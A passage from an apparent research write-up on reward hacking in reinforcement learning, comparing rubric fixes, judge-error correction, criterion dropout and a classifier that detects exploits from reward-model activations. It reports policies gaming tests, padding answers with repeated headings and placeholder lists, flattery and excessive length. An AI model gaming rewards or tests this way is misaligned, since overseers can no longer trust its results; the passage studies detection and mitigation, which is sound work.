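Of the two sources that Mahmoud and colleagues separated, RubricArmor mainly addresses gaps in the rubric, and RLR3 mainly addresses the judge's errors. Dropout spreads the pressure of training over more criteria without correcting either source, so it should help most when the policy relies heavily on a few weak criteria. The science runs fit this description. Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

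RLR3 also has hand-written vetoes for specific exploits. It sets the whole score to zero if a response contains repetitive loops or mixes languages.

A detector can also learn to recognise exploits without a written description. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used a reward model trained on human preferences in place of a rubric. They trained one model with reinforcement learning to exploit the reward model, while a small classifier learned to spot the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The classifier then reduced the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of programming answers that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits, the closest equivalent to repairing a rubric in advance, reduced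 it only to 32.3%.

A classifier trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others, such as flattery and excessive length, which a criterion written against test-gaming would not do. To use the method with rubrics, a developer would need access to the judge's internal activations, which commercial judges such as GPT-4o-mini don't provide.
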